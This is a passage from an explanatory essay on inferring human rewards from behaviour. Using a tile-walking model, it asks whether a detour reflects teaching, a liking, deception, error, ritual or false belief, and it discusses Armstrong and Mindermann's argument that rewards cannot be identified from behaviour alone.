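The degenerate pairs are absurd as descriptions of people, but teaching raises the same problem without anything absurd. Let $p_0$ be the planner of a literal demonstrator, which pursues whatever reward it receives. Let $p_T$ be a teaching planner, which takes the task reward $r$, adds the bonus for a rise $\Delta b$ in the learner's belief in the truth, and pursues the total. Then

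$$p_T(r) = p_0(r + \beta\,\Delta b)$$

One person has the ordinary reward but pursues it in a way that teaches observers. Another does what they like best, and they like it when others learn the truth. Both make every move with the same probability in every layout, in front of every audience and in every round. Moving the bonus for others learning the truth from the planner to the reward hardly changes the length of the program either, so simplicity doesn't favor either explanation.

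The hardest case is a person who enjoys others knowing that orange is safe. While orange is safe, this person meets the definition of a pedagogic demonstrator, because they value raising the learner's belief in the truth. Some tests can still reveal a different motive. If orange becomes dangerous, a teacher will want to show that, while someone who just likes orange may prefer to keep quiet. A person who cares only about the pleasure might accept a drug that gives them the feeling of having informed someone while the learner stays ignorant. But a person who enjoys others knowing any truth about the tiles, and who would refuse the drug, behaves like a teacher in every situation.

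One answer is that a factual difference can remain, because different processes can produce the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has an excellent hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and she calls, which ends the betting. She may want the money and have calculated that Bob probably doesn't have those cards. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has them. The two rewards are exact opposites here. Yet if Alice were a computer program, we could read its code to see whether it estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are good or bad. Similarly, a teacher's brain might contain a concern for the learner, while another person's might contain a delight in sharing facts. Those would be different causes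 even if they never led to different actions.

The opposite answer is that the only remaining question is what the learner should adopt. Alice's program seems easy to read because its variables have English names, and a brain has no such labels. Armstrong develops this point in a sequel to a 2020 essay. *Learning human preferences* explains that someone who knows everything about how an agent works can still label its parts "beliefs" and "preferences" in several ways. Finding the part of the brain that computes the belief bonus would not establish whether the person wants the bonus or whether it is part of how they pursue what they want.

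The second answer is right about the model, where the two sides of the equation describe the same calculation. The first is more plausible for real people, since people with different motives are unlikely to behave identically in every possible situation. According to the sequel, extra requirements can also restrict the labels, such as requiring that preferences change more slowly than beliefs.

Which reward the learner adopts matters in practice, even if no fact settles the choice. Suppose the household robot walks the seven-tile row for its owner while a guest who knows nothing about the tiles watches. The detour over orange gains the owner 0.32 points if the owner's reward includes the belief bonus, but loses 0.75 if it includes only the task reward.

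### Cases that defeat some of the tests

A person who always believes that a naive learner is watching will teach even in an empty room. An observer who doesn't know about this imaginary learner will conclude that the person probably likes orange. The wall test still works if the imaginary learner reasons like the literal observer. But an observer who can assume any audience can explain almost any detour as a lesson, because some possible learner would find it informative.

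Someone else may like orange only when a naive person is watching. Like a teacher, they walk straight when alone or in front of an informed person, stop stepping onto orange once the learner has caught on, and start again with a new learner. The wall test can still distinguish them from a teacher, because they will step onto orange even when the step teaches the learner nothing. To pass this test too, their liking would have to depend on how much the learner learns from each step, which would make it the belief bonus itself. The more tests we adjust a liking to pass, the closer it comes to a wish to inform.

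A person who imitates a teacher in order to mislead is more troubling. Suppose the tile above the row is purple and dangerous, and the person crosses it to make the learner think it is safe. The deceiver loses 2 points on the tile, in addition to the points lost on the detour. In the model, this is worthwhile only if $\beta$ is at least about 24, compared with about 7 for an honest teacher showing a safe tile. Deception therefore requires a stronger motive. But a deceiver can first win the learner's trust by teaching honestly about orange, which loses them no more points than it would anyone else, so their behavior matches a teacher's until they lie.

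Knowing the person's whole policy would expose this plan, because the policy includes what they will do when the time comes to lie, but an observer has only a record of past behavior. Checking the purple tile would also reveal the lie, but that is evidence about the tile rather than more behavior from the demonstrator.

People also exploit the opposite ambiguity by hiding a message in a practical action. Royka and colleagues mention people who scratch an eye with the middle finger so that they can deny having made an offensive gesture.

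### Does agreement between people answer the problem?

One can object that most of these hypotheses are too unlikely to take seriously. For example, the hypothesis that a person hates the goal and keeps reaching it by mistake should have a tiny prior probability. People also usually agree, without any formal analysis, about who is teaching and who is having fun.

There is some evidence that such judgments are widespread. Royka and colleagues asked people in three places which of two hand movements was communicative. One was an ordinary practical movement, and the other was the same movement either performed where it served no practical purpose or repeated three times. The table shows how often people chose the displaced or repeated movement, where guessing would give 50 percent. The Tsimane' farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, and San Borja is the nearest market town.

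| Participants | Displaced movement | Repeated movement |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 84% | 91% |
| San Borja | 61% | 76% |
| Tsimane' | 56% | 63% |

All three groups lean the same way, but by very different amounts. Royka and colleagues warn that they may have understood the task differently.

Armstrong and Mindermann respond to the objection that their result applies to people as well as machines. If it does, people who agree about someone's motives must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they specify what counts as roughly rational behavior and which rewards are likely. When observers start from the same assumptions, their agreement doesn't independently confirm their conclusion.

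The assumptions may still be good. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, suggests that people interpret others largely through empathy, by projecting their own beliefs and preferences onto them. This is sensible when the other person's mind is much like one's own, but an observer has less reason to trust it when interpreting an ant that leads a follower to food.

The objection also doesn't address the hardest case, a reward that includes what others believe. Such a reward isn't contrived, since many people enjoy sharing what they know.

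Armstrong rejects the conclusion that we can't know anything about what people want. In his optimistic scenario, a learning program can tell biases from preferences after seeing a few labeled examples of each. In his pessimistic one, the two are too entangled in the brain for a few examples to separate them. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) pursues the optimistic scenario by training a program to infer rewards directly from behavior, using tasks whose rewards are known. The tile game would suit this approach, since the experimenters set the points and told some people to teach. But a program trained on those data would copy the experimenters' decision to count only the points as the reward, so it would treat the wish to teach as part of the planner.

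### What each test takes for granted

Each row of the table gives the assumption that matters most for one test and what can happen if it is false.

| Test | Assumption | How the test fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring one reward from several environments | The planner is known | A wrong reward fits every environment if the planner is wrong in a matching way |
| Looking for behavior that no reward on tiles and moves can produce | The reward depends only on physical features | A reward for what others believe produces the same behavior as teaching |
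| Showing the same learner the same thing again | A liking is stable | A liking that wears off fades as a lesson does |
| Comparing audiences | The observer knows who the person thinks is watching | A teacher with an imaginary learner detours when alone and seems to like orange |
| Moving the tile or adding a wall | The observer knows what the person expects a learner to infer | A teacher who thinks the new detour is informative seems to like orange |

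All five tests also need at least a roughly correct planner. Skalse and Abate argue that no model of how people act on their preferences will realistically be free of error, so we need to know how much error an inference can tolerate.

### Other reasons for an inefficient path

Some of the other causes of a detour are just as hard to tell apart by watching.

Exaggerated behavior may also be an error. Repetition soon rules out a random slip, but not a systematic mistake. Someone who is bad at planning routes may take the same detour every day while wanting the shortest path. The observer can test for this by pointing out the shorter route and seeing whether the person switches. A teacher or a person who likes orange would have no reason to switch.

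An observer can check the floor for an obstacle, but can't so easily detect a sore knee that makes one turn painful. The path is the same whether the person can't make a move or would hate to make it. The difference matters to a robot, which can ignore a constraint that comes from the person's knee but should respect an owner's dislike of the tile.

A person who falsely believes that white tiles are dangerous walks around them just like someone who dislikes white. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that behavior alone can't determine a person's reward, beliefs and discount factor together. By their count, behavior on a two-row grid of 14 tiles with four moves per tile provides 42 independent numbers, while a full explanation contains 827.

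Economists often close this gap by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which rules out false beliefs. They can also assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that reasonably assumed a server wants to win the game, then inferred what the players believe about how serve direction affects their chances.

Even if we know someone's reward and their beliefs about the current environment are correct, we may not be able to predict what they will do elsewhere. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how each affects its patients. Suppose it must now choose for patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by another drug. One set of beliefs that fits all the observations implies success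 rates of 20 percent for the first treatment and 80 percent for the second, while another that fits equally well implies 80 and 40 percent. The preferred treatment differs between the two, so the observations rule out neither choice. The paper also proves exactly when observations do rule out at least one choice in a new environment of this kind.

People also take detours as a ritual, because that is how their group does things. According to research that Royka and colleagues discuss, people see behavior as ritual when they can't work out what causes it. A ritual detour may continue without an audience and may not fade, so it can look like a liking for orange. If the person protests when somebody else skips the detour, that suggests they think it is the proper way, since someone who merely enjoys it has no reason to object. Children protested like this when a puppet left out a step. But a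 teacher may also correct a pupil, so a protest doesn't rule out teaching.

### Asking the demonstrator

The observer can also ask the person why they took the detour. A one-sentence answer can reveal a sore knee, a false belief or an imaginary audience, which would take many rounds to infer. It can also help distinguish teaching from a liking for orange. Suppose 90 percent of teachers would say they were teaching, and so would 30 percent of people who like orange, because it sounds more respectable. Hearing this answer triples the odds of teaching over a liking for orange, from 6:1 to 18:1. It doesn't help distinguish a teacher from a deceiver, who gives the same answer.

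Sincere people can be wrong about themselves too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people's judgments of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and in which people failed to notice their own biases. A deeper difficulty is that talking is itself behavior, so an observer with no assumptions about the planner can treat "I like orange" as a sound the person makes in certain situations. Armstrong compares this to hearing a dishonest politician, whose speech we don't take as information about its literal subject. To learn from testimony, the observer has to assume that people often mean what they say.

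Asking can also change the behavior that follows. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot asks a person for new demonstrations that attend to features the earlier ones neglected. It interprets the new demonstrations on the assumption that the person's attention has changed but their reward has not. An observer who says "show me again what you do about orange" should likewise expect a demonstration made for the observer's benefit. If the person now exaggerates more, that is weak evidence about why they took the first detour.

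In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of. Different biases affect the two, so the differences between them may help reveal what a person actually prefers. Martin expects observers would still need some labeled examples of bias, but perhaps fewer.

For a detour, the observer could ask whether the person would want a robot to cross orange on their behalf when nobody is around. Someone who likes orange being visited should say yes, while a teacher should say no. The observer could also ask whether the robot should show visitors that orange is safe. This second question is useful even for someone who enjoys others knowing that orange is safe, because the answer shows which part of their reward the robot should adopt. They may decide only when asked, so their answer may not reflect an existing preference, but the robot could still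 act on it.
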